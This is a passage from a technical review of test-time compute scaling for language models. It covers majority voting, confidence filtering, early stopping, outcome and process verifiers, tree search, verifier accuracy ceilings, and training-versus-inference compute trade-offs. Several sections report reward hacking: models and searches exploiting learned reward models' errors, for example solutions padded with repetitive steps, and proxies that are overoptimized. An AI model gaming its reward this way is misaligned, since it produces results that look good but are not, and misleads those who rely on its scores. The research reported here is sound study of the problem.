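In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. Switching it on made wrong answers more alike in all ten comparisons, which hurts voting. On MATH-500, for example, the chance that two wrong answers from the 32-billion-parameter model would match rose from 30 to 49 percent. But the models were also wrong less often, and the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 37 to 14 percent on average.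 The two effects roughly canceled, so on MATH-500 a vote among eight answers closed about a quarter of the gap between single-answer accuracy and 100 percent, whether or not the models reasoned.

Closing a quarter of the gap adds little when the gap is small, however. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge (2025)* found that gains for recent models level off early and sometimes reverse, and it recommended reserving the method for hard problems.

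### Weighting and filtering the votes

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each answer's vote by the probability the model gave to its chain of reasoning, adjusted for length. PaLM scored 74.1 percent on GSM8K with these weights and 74.4 percent with equal votes, because the model gave nearly the same probability to good and bad chains.

*Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepConf, which measures how strongly the model favors a few tokens at each step and averages this over stretches of about 2,000 tokens. A chain can then score badly because of one shaky passage or a weak ending, which an average over the whole chain might hide. The version below counts only the 10 percent of chains with the most confident endings, about 51 of 512, and weights their votes by confidence.

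| Model | Contest | One answer | Vote among 512 | Filtered vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 71.7% | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Each contest has only 30 problems, so GPT-OSS-120B's rise from 97.0 to 99.9 percent is worth less than one problem, and DeepSeek-8B's gain is worth about four. The last row shows the danger of filtering. When a model is confident in a wrong answer, the filter discards the votes that might have outweighed it. Weighting all 512 votes by average confidence, with no filter, changed almost nothing, moving GPT-OSS-120B from 97.0 to 97.1 percent on AIME 2025.

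Althoubi tested a broader set of tasks, and none of the 280 combinations of weighting method, benchmark and model beat a plain vote after a statistical correction for the number of comparisons. Weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5 percent of the time, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3 percent of cases. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, a high probability for the final answer indicated a correct answer with reasoning off but an error with it on. Althoubi drew only eight samples per problem, which leaves little to filter, so the study does not refute Fu and colleagues' gains with 512. But it suggests that weighting is not worthwhile at the sample sizes most people can afford. For agents that carry out tasks on websites, *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents (2026)* likewise reports only 43.8 percent for DeepConf against 43.2 for a plain vote.

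### Stopping early

The more reliable gains have been in reducing the computation that voting needs. Fu and colleagues note that raising Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 68 to 82 percent by voting took 511 extra reasoning chains per question and 100 million extra tokens. Much of that computation is wasted because easy questions need only a few votes.

*Scaling with Confidence (2026)* builds on a stopping rule from 2023 called Adaptive-Consistency. After each new answer, the rule compares the two leading candidates and calculates the probability that the current leader would also win with unlimited samples. If the first four answers agree, that probability is 1 − (1/2)^5, or 97 percent, assuming every split between the two candidates was equally likely beforehand. With a threshold of 95 percent, sampling stops there. At four votes to one, the probability is only 89 percent, so sampling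 continues. *Best-of-∞ (2025)* explicitly aims to approach the accuracy of an infinitely large vote on a finite budget by using adaptive sampling.

DeepConf completes 16 chains to set a confidence threshold, then abandons any later chain as soon as its confidence falls below that threshold. It also stops sampling once one answer has 95 percent of the weighted vote. With GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, this used 84.7 percent fewer tokens than a full vote of 512 chains, and accuracy rose from 97.1 to 97.9 percent. Across the three models and four math contests that Fu and colleagues report, the strict version saved between 44 and 85 percent of tokens, occasionally with a small loss of accuracy.

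Deciding after every answer whether to draw another prevents the chains from running in parallel. In *Parallel-Probe*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on a small Qwen3 model with up to 64 chains per problem. Adaptive-Consistency used 28 percent fewer tokens than a full vote, but a user would have to wait for 680,000 tokens to be generated in sequence instead of 32,000.

Their own method starts all the chains at once and makes each one state a provisional answer every 500 tokens. It drops chains that keep disagreeing with the majority and stops the rest once the majority answer has been stable for a while. On average, the answer that eventually won first took the lead when the longest chain was 31 percent complete. For the same small model, the method cut the wait by 36 percent and total tokens by 22 percent, with accuracy of 23.3 percent against 22.8. All of these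 rules reach the model's most common answer sooner, whether or not it is correct.

### Overruling the vote

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, measured how much choosing better among samples could improve the accuracy of recent open models. They gave 150 contest problems to three models and took 16 samples each. The majority vote was right 78.4 percent of the time, and at least one sample was correct 87.7 percent of the time. When the vote was wrong, the samples included a correct answer in only 43 percent of cases. A perfect selector would therefore correct fewer than half of the vote's errors at this sample size, and the rest could be corrected only by generating new answers.

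Ma and Zhang tried three sources of new answers. They drew eight answers from each and replaced the original majority answer only if enough of the eight agreed on a different one. Eight more reasoning chains from the same model almost never changed the result. Having the model write programs and running them on a computer worked better. When six of the eight programs had to agree, they corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. A stronger second model corrected more, but using that model's eight answers alone worked at least as well.

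More chains from the same model can help if the model is given its earlier attempts. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling of Divergent-Convergent Reasoning*, gave GPT-OSS-120B 25 of its own solutions to a problem and told it to find where they diverged, rework those steps, and consider whether a minority was correct. On AIME 2024, the share of problems on which most of its answers were correct rose from 76.7 to 90.0 percent. A version that repeats the review until eight reviewers agree reached an average accuracy of 93.3 percent, with 27 percent fewer model calls than the single round of review. On MATH-500, the single round gained less than a point. When the pool for AIME 2024 included solutions from weaker models, the share of problems with mostly correct answers was 83.3 percent instead of 90.0, as wrong solutions sometimes misled the stronger model.

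## Learned verifiers and tree search over reasoning steps, from 2021

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school problems. At the time, the usual way to improve a model's math was to make the model larger. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 models on GSM8K, meaning they trained them further on worked solutions. Extrapolating from the results, they estimated that a fine-tuned model would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80 percent of the problems, nearly 60,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3. They proposed training a second model to recognize correct solutions. Unlike a vote, this model could in principle pick out a correct answer that appears only once among a hundred.

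### Training a model to grade answers

Their verifier is an outcome reward model. It reads a problem and a finished solution and outputs the probability that the solution is correct. Cobbe and colleagues built it in three steps:

1. Fine-tune a language model, the generator, on the 7,500 training problems.
2. Have the generator write 100 solutions to each of these problems, and label a solution correct if its final answer is right.
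3. Train a second model to predict the labels.

For each new problem, the generator writes 100 solutions and the system returns the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-n, with n = 100.

The generator went through the training problems only twice. Further passes kept improving its accuracy on a single attempt, but they made it overconfident and its answers less varied, so it was less likely to solve a problem at least once in 100 attempts. That would have hurt the whole system, because a verifier can only choose among the solutions the generator produces.

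With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator and a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Selecting among solutions with the verifier therefore improved results about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. But generating 100 solutions and scoring them all with the verifier takes about seven times as much compute as generating one solution of the same length with the large model, by the rule of thumb for inference compute.

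The labels are also imperfect, because some solutions reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, so Cobbe and colleagues suspected that verifiers often rely on fairly coarse clues instead of checking the reasoning closely.

### Selecting for the verifier's mistakes

Accuracy rose as the 6-billion-parameter generator produced more solutions per problem, up to about 400, and then fell. Adding samples can't reduce coverage, so the verifier must have been making worse choices. A larger batch is more likely to include a wrong solution that the verifier scores above every correct one. If one solution in 1,000 is like this, a batch of 100 has a 10 percent chance of containing at least one, and a batch of 3,200 has a 96 percent chance.

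Letting several high-scoring solutions vote on the answer reduces this risk. Voting worked best among the top three to five solutions out of 100 samples, and among about the top 30 out of 3,200.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect on general instructions instead of math. Human judgments would have cost too much, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in their place. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on the labels. They then picked the answer with the highest proxy score out of n and scored it with the gold model.

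To express how hard best-of-n selects, they used the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from that of ordinary samples:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula for the KL divergence comes from ranking all the answers the model might write by score, from u = 0 for the worst to u = 1 for the best. A single sample is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, while the best of n samples has density n × u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of this density over the selected answers, which is log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, so each tenfold increase in samples adds about 2.3.

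With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The score rises, peaks at d = α/2β and then falls. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example:

| Samples | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

In this example, 16 samples give about four fifths of the maximum gain. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

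Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise with the same spread, an answer that scores two points above average has a true quality one point above average, on average. Such noise halves the gain but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the reversal to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well after the extra length stops helping.

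Larger proxies and more training data both helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that performance grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence. Since K is close to log n, where n is the number of samples, drawing more samples eventually stops helping unless the verifier also gets more data.

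### Grading each step

An outcome reward model is trained on one label per solution, so it has to infer where a wrong solution went wrong. On hard problems most solutions contain a mistake, so the label "wrong" provides little information. A process reward model is instead trained on a label for each step.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues had people mark each step of model-written solutions to MATH problems as good, neutral or bad, stopping at the first mistake. Their process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the solution's score is the product of these probabilities. A five-step solution with every step at 0.98 scores 0.90, but lowering one step to 0.3 reduces the score to 0.28.

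| Test | Solutions per problem | Majority vote | Outcome model | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (selection) | 1,860 | 69.6% | 72.4% | 78.2% |
| Recent exams, 234 problems | 100 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The process model's lead over the outcome model on MATH grew as more solutions were sampled per problem, so it was less likely to score a wrong solution highly. Both models were also tested on calculus, chemistry and physics exams and AMC math contests released after their pretraining data was collected. The outcome model did worse than a simple majority vote on the three science and calculus exams, and beat the vote overall only because of its results on the AMC contests.

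The two verifiers had learned from different solutions, so this was not a clean comparison. Human labels were too expensive to run a clean one, so Lightman and colleagues used their large process model to label solutions for smaller verifiers. These received identical solutions and differed only in the kind of label. Verifiers trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. Whole-solution labels worked better when they came from the large process model than when they came from checking the final answer, because the process model caught many solutions that reached the right answer by luck.

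It also mattered which solutions got labels. Choosing mainly wrong solutions that an early verifier found convincing made labeling about 2.6 times as efficient.

### Step labels without human graders

*Math-Shepherd* (Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human graders with more sampling. The researchers defined a good step as one from which a model can still reach the correct answer. To label a step, they had a language model complete the solution from that point several times, eight in their main experiments, and used software to check the final answers. If three of the eight are right, the "soft" label is 3/8 and the "hard" label is 1, because at least one completion succeeded. Verifiers trained on soft or hard labels performed about equally well.

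This resembles the earliest form of Monte Carlo tree search, which judged a Go position by playing random games from it. It has a similar weakness, since a model can recover from a wrong step or get the answer by luck. The hard labels were 86 percent accurate with four completions when checked against 160 hand-labeled steps. They became less accurate with more completions, because each extra one is another chance for a bad step to lead to the right answer.

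The results below are for choosing among 256 solutions. Here a solution's score is that of its weakest step.

| Generator | Benchmark | Majority vote | Outcome model | Math-Shepherd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | GSM8K | 88.0% | 91.8% | 93.2% |
| LLaMA2-70B | MATH-500 | 39.4% | 40.4% | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek-67B | MATH-500 | 45.4% | 45.3% | 47.0% |

A problem from a Hungarian school exam shows how the two verifiers differ. An arithmetic sequence starts at 18, and its first six terms have the same sum as its first seven. The problem asks for the thirteenth term, which is −18. One wrong solution gives the sum of the first six terms as 90 + 15d instead of 108 + 15d and ends with −8. The outcome model scored this solution 0.84 and a solution ending in −18 only 0.73. Math-Shepherd scored the faulty step 0.53 and later steps that depended on it 0.38, so it chose the solution ending in −18.

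Peiyi Wang and colleagues also found that verifiers don't transfer well between generators, so a verifier needs updating as its generator improves. On MATH, their automatic labels worked better than Lightman and colleagues' human labels, partly because the human labels were for solutions by GPT-4, whose solutions were written differently from those of the open models tested here. A small verifier that scored a large generator's solutions did worse than a plain vote. When they used their verifier as a reward to train Mistral-7B, the model improved so much that voting beat the verifier at choosing among its MATH solutions, by 42.3 to 41.1 percent.

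### Beam search

A process reward model can score a solution before it is finished, so a system can abandon bad starts early. The simplest method is beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial solutions. At every step, it extends each one in several ways, scores the results and keeps only the best.

Suppose a ticket costs $12 and groups of five or more get 25 percent off, and the question is what six tickets cost. The model writes four opening steps:

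| Opening step | Score |
|---|---|
| A: At full price, 6 × 12 = 72 | 0.95 |
| B: Each ticket costs 12 × 0.75 = 9 | 0.90 |
| C: Only five tickets get the discount | 0.30 |
| D: Each ticket costs 25 − 12 = 13 | 0.05 |

With room for two, the search keeps A and B and continues each in two ways. The total score is the product of the step scores:

| Continuation | Step score | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A, then 72 × 0.75 = 54 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
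| A, then 72 − 25 = 47 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B, then 6 × 9 = 54 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| B, then 5 × 9 + 12 = 57 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

The search returns 54. It generated eight steps, the same number as in four complete two-step solutions, but none of the last four continued openings C or D. The risk is that the verifier's mistakes take effect earlier. If the verifier had scored a correct but unusual opening at 0.2, the search would have dropped it permanently, whereas best-of-n would have completed the solution.

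### Tree of Thoughts

A search can also use the language model itself as the verifier, with no extra training. Yao, Yu and colleagues tried this in *Tree of Thoughts* (2023) with GPT-4 on the Game of 24, where a player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, a player can start with 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Then 10 − 4 = 6, and 4 × 6 = 24.

Each of the three operations is one step of the search. The system gives GPT-4 the remaining numbers, and GPT-4 proposes several possible operations. The system then prompts it to rate whether the numbers left after each operation can still make 24, as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". For example, it should rate 5, 5 and 14 as "sure" because they add up to 24, and 1, 2 and 3 as "impossible" because they are too small. The system collects three ratings for each candidate, keeps the best five candidates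 and moves on to the next operation.

| Method, on 100 fairly hard games | Solved |
|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 4% |
| Vote among 100 chains | 9% |
| 100 chains, counting any success | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one candidate | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five | 74% |

About 60 percent of the ordinary chains had already failed after the first operation, because no continuation could reach 24. GPT-4 wrote the first few words of these chains without checking whether 24 would still be reachable, so the rest of the text it generated for them was wasted.

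The search needed far more model calls. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) counts about 280 per game, four for each of about 70 candidate states. But the extra attempts don't fully explain the improvement, because a hundred chains with a perfect selector solved only 49 percent of games.

However, the game suits tree search unusually well. It takes three steps, each with few options, and the model can often judge a position quickly. An ordinary program can solve any instance of the game by trying at most 3,888 sequences of operations. Yao and colleagues' result shows that GPT-4 could guide a search, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 could judge a step in a difficult proof.

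### Monte Carlo tree search over text

Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo used, keeps the whole tree and selects where to look next after each simulation, so it can return to a branch that beam search would have permanently dropped. For text, each branch is a reasoning step, and a process reward model usually estimates its value.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling*, compared the two and found tree search slightly more accurate, with fewer tokens used on average. Its drawback is the waiting time, because each simulation depends on the results of earlier ones and they can't simply run side by side. On a few hard problems, the search can occupy a server for a long time without reaching a good answer.

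Their remedy is to stop the search once every open branch scores below the threshold for acceptance. If a solution's score is the product of its step scores, adding a step can never raise it, so no continuation of those branches can succeed. That condition was met in only about 5 percent of cases on MATH-500, so they loosened the rule to disregard branches with a poor first step. Combined with running several simulations at once, the looser rule made the slowest 1 percent of requests up to 2.8 times faster than in an ordinary tree search, with no loss of accuracy.

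### Why DeepSeek gave up on both

By 2024, AlphaGo's method of searching, training on the results and searching again seemed a natural fit for language models. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried it without success while developing R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. Companies seldom publish their failures, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) has a section on unsuccessful attempts that covers both process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search.

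DeepSeek had three objections to process reward models, which *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) also recounts. The first two are that it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. The third is that a model trained against a learned reward model learns to score well without reasoning well, so the reward model needs regular retraining. This is the effect that Gao and colleagues measured, in a setting where training exploits the reward model's errors over many thousands of updates.

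DeepSeek's tree search failed for different reasons. The number of possible continuations grows far faster in text than in a board game, so DeepSeek limited how many times the search could extend each point in the tree. It then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also needed a value model to guide every step, but DeepSeek could not train a good one and so could not reproduce AlphaGo's cycle of search and training.

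DeepSeek instead trained R1's precursor, R1-Zero, with simple rules that checked the final answer and the format. A model trained this way explores within one long chain of thought, where it can detect a mistake and go back without any outside search.

These were one company's attempts early in one project, and they concern training more than answering, so they don't show that search over steps is useless. *DeepSearch* (2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search during reinforcement learning to find correct solutions that ordinary sampling misses. It cuts the text every 256 tokens, which avoids having to define a step and allows about 64 levels within a budget of 16,384 tokens. Longer pieces gave the tree fewer branches and made it less likely to find a correct path.

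Search also remains attractive where software can check each step exactly. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a learned step verifier is as opaque and as easy to game as a learned outcome verifier. It proposes specifying the kinds of input and output allowed for each operation a program may use, so that software can check every step without a learned verifier. This works only for reasoning that can be written as such operations.

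### Verifiers that reason in words

The process reward models described so far score each step without generating any text. A critic is a language model that explains what is wrong with a solution before judging it, so it can use additional inference compute to check the solution. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), researchers found in 2024 that existing process reward models mostly failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and that language models prompted to criticize each step did better.

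DeepSeek returned to learned verifiers in November 2025 with DeepSeekMath-V2, a model for written proofs, where checking the final answer helps little. DeepSeek trained a verifier to find flaws in proofs, then used it to reward a model that writes them. The proof writer also learned to look for flaws in its own proofs and fix them before finalizing them. To help the verifier keep catching flaws as the writer improved, DeepSeek used more compute to check difficult new proofs and trained the verifier on the results.

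A critic can also read all the candidates together and choose one, but this is slow. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) report in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* that one such method takes about 130 seconds for 16 candidates, while their own verifier takes 0.006 seconds. Their verifier is a single transformer layer that reads the generator's internal activations for all the candidates at once, so a candidate's score can depend on how many others agree with it and on the reasoning they used.

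This improved the accuracy of best-of-64 on hard math problems by up to 6 percent over strong alternatives. The verifier is fast enough to score provisional answers while the generator is still generating. Stopping as soon as a provisional answer scored as likely enough to be right gave the same accuracy in less than half the time. But the experiments used a generator with only 1.5 billion parameters, and a verifier that reads one model's internal numbers will need retraining for the next model.

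### How finely to check

Checking every step costs compute that could have paid for more candidates. Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi (2026), in *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling*, argue from a mathematical model that fine checking is worthwhile when the problem is hard or the budget is large. Their measurements on MATH-500 support only part of this:

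| Problems | Candidates | Best-of-n, outcome model | Beam search, process model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 88.3% | 85.7% |
| Easy | 32 | 89.7% | 87.4% |
| Hard | 4 | 41.2% | 43.8% |
| Hard | 32 | 55.4% | 63.1% |

Step-level checking did better on hard problems, and its advantage was greater with the larger budget. On easy problems it did worse at both budgets, although the paper's text describes it as better at the larger one. The comparison changes the search method along with the verifier, so either or both could explain the difference. A method that adjusts how finely it checks to suit the problem scored 78.5 percent on all of MATH-500, against 76.1 percent for the best fixed method. Its gain on the AIME contest was one problem out of 30.

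### Does an imperfect verifier put a ceiling on resampling?

Stroebl and colleagues argued in 2024 that no amount of resampling can make up for a verifier that accepts wrong answers. Suppose a system keeps generating answers until the verifier accepts one. If each answer is correct with probability p, and the verifier accepts every correct answer and a share f of the wrong ones, then

P(accepted answer is correct) = p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

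The formula does not include the number of attempts, so making more of them does not raise accuracy. With f = 5 percent, a model that is right 10 percent of the time reaches 69 percent accuracy. A stronger model that is right 75 percent of the time does better with a single unchecked answer. The ceiling is lower for weaker models, and one that is right 1 percent of the time reaches only 17 percent.

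If f, the share of wrong answers the verifier accepts, falls from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, the first model's ceiling rises from 69 to 96 percent. Improving the verifier can therefore help more than improving the generator. A second check also raises the ceiling if its mistakes are independent of the first one's, but two models trained on similar data may well accept the same wrong answers.

The formula also assumes that the system returns the first accepted answer. The system could instead take a vote among many accepted answers, as Cobbe and colleagues did with their high-scoring solutions. If 69 percent of accepted answers are correct, the vote will almost always be right. At 17 percent, it will be right only if the mistakes are spread over many different answers, and mistakes that the same verifier accepts may have a lot in common.

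The ceiling disappears when f is zero. A proof checker for formal mathematics comes close to that, so only coverage limits what more attempts can achieve there. Unit tests are less reliable, because a wrong program can pass every test written for it.

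## Trading training compute against inference compute, from 2023

A developer who wants better answers can train a larger model once or let a smaller one work longer on every question. In 2023, the standard advice on model size did not account for this choice. It came from a 2022 DeepMind study known as Chinchilla, in which Hoffmann and colleagues worked out how best to split a fixed training budget between parameters and training text. Developers took from it a rule of thumb, about 20 training tokens per parameter, which was the same however much people would later use the model.

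### Compute over a model's lifetime

Adding the two rules of thumb for training and inference gives the total compute over a model's lifetime:

lifetime compute = 6ND + 2NT

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and T the number of tokens the model processes in use. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, looked for the N and D that minimize this total at a given quality. They measured quality by loss, a model's error at predicting text, using the formula from the Chinchilla study:

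loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.336 + 410.7 / D^0.283

Size and data have separate terms in the fitted loss formula, so more of one can make up for less of the other. A model with 30 billion parameters and 1.56 trillion training tokens has a loss of 1.69 + 0.123 + 0.146, or about 1.96. A model with 16.4 billion parameters reaches the same loss with 3.27 trillion tokens (1.69 + 0.150 + 0.118). The first model uses the least training compute possible for this loss. It has 52 tokens per parameter because the formula departs from the rule of 20 at this size. The smaller model takes 15 percent more compute to train but 45 percent less for each token in use.

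| Tokens processed in use | Lifetime FLOP, 30 billion parameters | Lifetime FLOP, 16.4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 trillion | 3.11 × 10^23 | 3.38 × 10^23 |
| 1.5 trillion | 3.71 × 10^23 | 3.71 × 10^23 |
| 5 trillion | 5.81 × 10^23 | 4.86 × 10^23 |

The better choice changes at about 1.5 trillion inference tokens. In the chat data that Sardana and colleagues used, a request and its reply averaged 285 tokens, so reaching that total would take about 5.3 billion requests. At 20,000 tokens per answer, it would take 75 million.

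Small models have an even greater advantage when cost is measured in dollars, because chips do far less useful arithmetic per second when generating text than when training. Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips run at 1 percent of peak speed when generating text and 50 percent when training. Under those assumptions, the cheapest model that matches the 30-billion-parameter model's quality over 5 trillion tokens of use has 8.58 billion parameters and is trained on 12.1 trillion tokens. It costs 58 percent less over its lifetime.

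"Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" calculates how large a model should be, and how much data to train it on, given the expected demand for it. To check that small models keep improving with more training, the paper tests 47 models with up to 6 billion parameters. The smallest was trained on as many as 10,000 tokens per parameter, and its loss was still falling. But it fell more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary training runs predicts, so the calculation probably overstates the benefit of very long training. The developer also has to guess the demand for a model before training it.

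According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training data to active parameters in models with downloadable weights grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022, and by August 2025 recent models had about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

### How much can be exchanged

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) compared several ways of exchanging one kind of compute for the other. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their estimates of how far each one goes, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

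| Technique | Span in training compute | Span in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, more training data | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pruning (removing weights that matter little) | about 1 | about 1 |
| Repeated sampling, cheap check | 3 | 6 |
| Repeated sampling, expensive check | 1 | 1.45 |

When checking answers takes little compute, a million times more inference can replace up to a thousand times more training. When checking takes a lot, the limit is about 28 times more inference for ten times less training. As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson expected each technique to cut either kind of compute about tenfold in exchange for a somewhat more than tenfold increase in the other. Jones's Hex players fall in the same range, since ten times more training could replace 15 times more search.

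Epoch AI drew a conclusion about budgets from this. Suppose a company spends 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference. If it can multiply the first by ten and divide the second by ten with no loss of quality, it will spend 10 + 10 = 20 units instead of 101. More generally, if 10^β times more training allows 10^α times less inference, the total is lowest when

training compute / inference compute = α / β

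At that point, a small shift in either direction adds as much on one side as it saves on the other. If the exchange is one-for-one, the company should therefore spend equally on training and inference, and the two budgets should differ tenfold only if α and β do. This argument holds only if the company can still make the exchange at its current level of spending. If it has no ways left to reduce inference compute, inference can account for most of its costs indefinitely.

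### Choosing a method by difficulty

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024), Snell, Lee and colleagues tested the trade-off between training and inference compute on 500 MATH problems with PaLM 2-S*, a Google model. They first compared two methods to find the best use of a fixed amount of inference compute.

The first was revision. Prompting alone did not get models to correct themselves reliably, so Snell and colleagues trained PaLM on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a correct one. They favored wrong answers that resembled the correct one, so that the model would learn to repair a solution instead of starting again. The trained model then wrote up to 64 answers in a row, each based on the latest four. Accuracy kept rising well past the four revisions used in training, but the model also turned about 38 percent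 of its correct answers into wrong ones, so a verifier or a vote had to choose among all the answers in the sequence. With this selection step, revising was slightly more accurate than making the same number of independent attempts.

The second method was search guided by a process reward model, which was trained on automatically generated step labels like Math-Shepherd's. Beam search did much better than best-of-n on small budgets but often fell behind it on large ones. Lookahead search, which writes a few steps further before scoring each step, generally did worst for the compute it used. Snell and colleagues attributed this to search exploiting the reward model's errors. Some of the solutions it chose ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long.

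The best method depended on how hard a problem was for the model. Snell and colleagues sampled 2,048 answers to each problem and sorted the problems into five equal groups by the share of correct answers. On the easiest problems, using the whole budget for one sequence of revisions worked best, while harder ones needed a mix of revisions and new attempts. Beam search got worse with a larger budget in the two easiest groups but consistently beat best-of-n in the third and fourth. In the hardest group, no search method made much progress.

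With the best setting for each difficulty group, 64 answers with revision outperformed 256 independent ones, and 16 answers with search nearly matched best-of-n with 64. These results are the source of the often quoted fourfold saving. A real system doesn't know the correct answers, so Snell and colleagues also sorted the problems by the verifier's average score, which worked almost as well except for search on large budgets. But they didn't count the compute used for sorting. It took 2,048 answers per problem, many times what the method saved, so the fourfold figure shows what would be possible if judging difficulty took no compute.

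### Against a model 14 times larger

Snell and colleagues then compared this model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters and answered each question once. Training a model M times larger on the same text multiplies both terms of the lifetime formula by M. If the small model is allowed the same total, it can multiply its inference compute by

M + 3 × (D / T) × (M − 1)

T here is the number of tokens processed in use before any extra inference. With M = 14, the allowance for the three levels of use they considered is:

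| Tokens in use per training token (T / D) | Extra inference allowed |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

When a model is rarely used, the compute saved in training can be enough for hundreds of attempts per question, but heavy use spreads that saving over far more questions.

The small model generally did better on easy and medium problems, and on some hard ones when use was light, while the larger model generally did better on hard problems or under heavy use. On the hardest problems, extra inference helped very little at any budget, because the small model so rarely found a correct approach that there was little to select or repair.

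The comparison favored the small model in some ways. The larger model got no extra inference compute, and all of its extra training compute went into size rather than more data. The figures are now dated, since they describe a 2023 model that needed special training to revise its answers at all. The trade-off should still depend on difficulty and on the amount of use, because that dependence follows from the arithmetic and from coverage.

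### Why small models cost more than they seem to

*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) also favored small models, finding that they gave the best trade-offs between accuracy and compute when used with advanced inference methods. Both studies counted only arithmetic. In *Kinetics*, Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025) also counted the movement of data from memory and reached a different conclusion.

Chains of reasoning that run together can share each read of the model's parameters, but each chain needs its own KV cache. Small models save relatively little cache memory. For a text of 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-0.6B needs a cache of 3.5 gigabytes, about three times the size of the model. Qwen3-32B has 53 times as many parameters, but its cache is only 2.3 times as large.

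With this included, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 needed fewer resources on the AIME 2024 contest than the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions, even to reach accuracies below 40 percent. Sadhukhan and colleagues concluded that extra resources should go first to a larger model, up to about 14 billion parameters, and only then to longer chains or more attempts. The threshold was 7 billion in another model family, and it should change again for designs that read only part of the cache for each token.

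### Training a model for repeated sampling

Sardana and colleagues took the number of tokens in use as given. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, let a model's size determine how many attempts it gets. They chose parameters N, training tokens D and attempts k together to maximize coverage under two limits:

- 6ND ≤ training budget
- 2Nk ≤ inference budget for each token of the answer

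With fixed budgets for training and inference compute, halving a model's size doubles both the text it can train on and the number of attempts it can make. Roberts and colleagues fitted their formulas to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, and found that the best choice is a much smaller model, trained on far more text, than the Chinchilla rule suggests.

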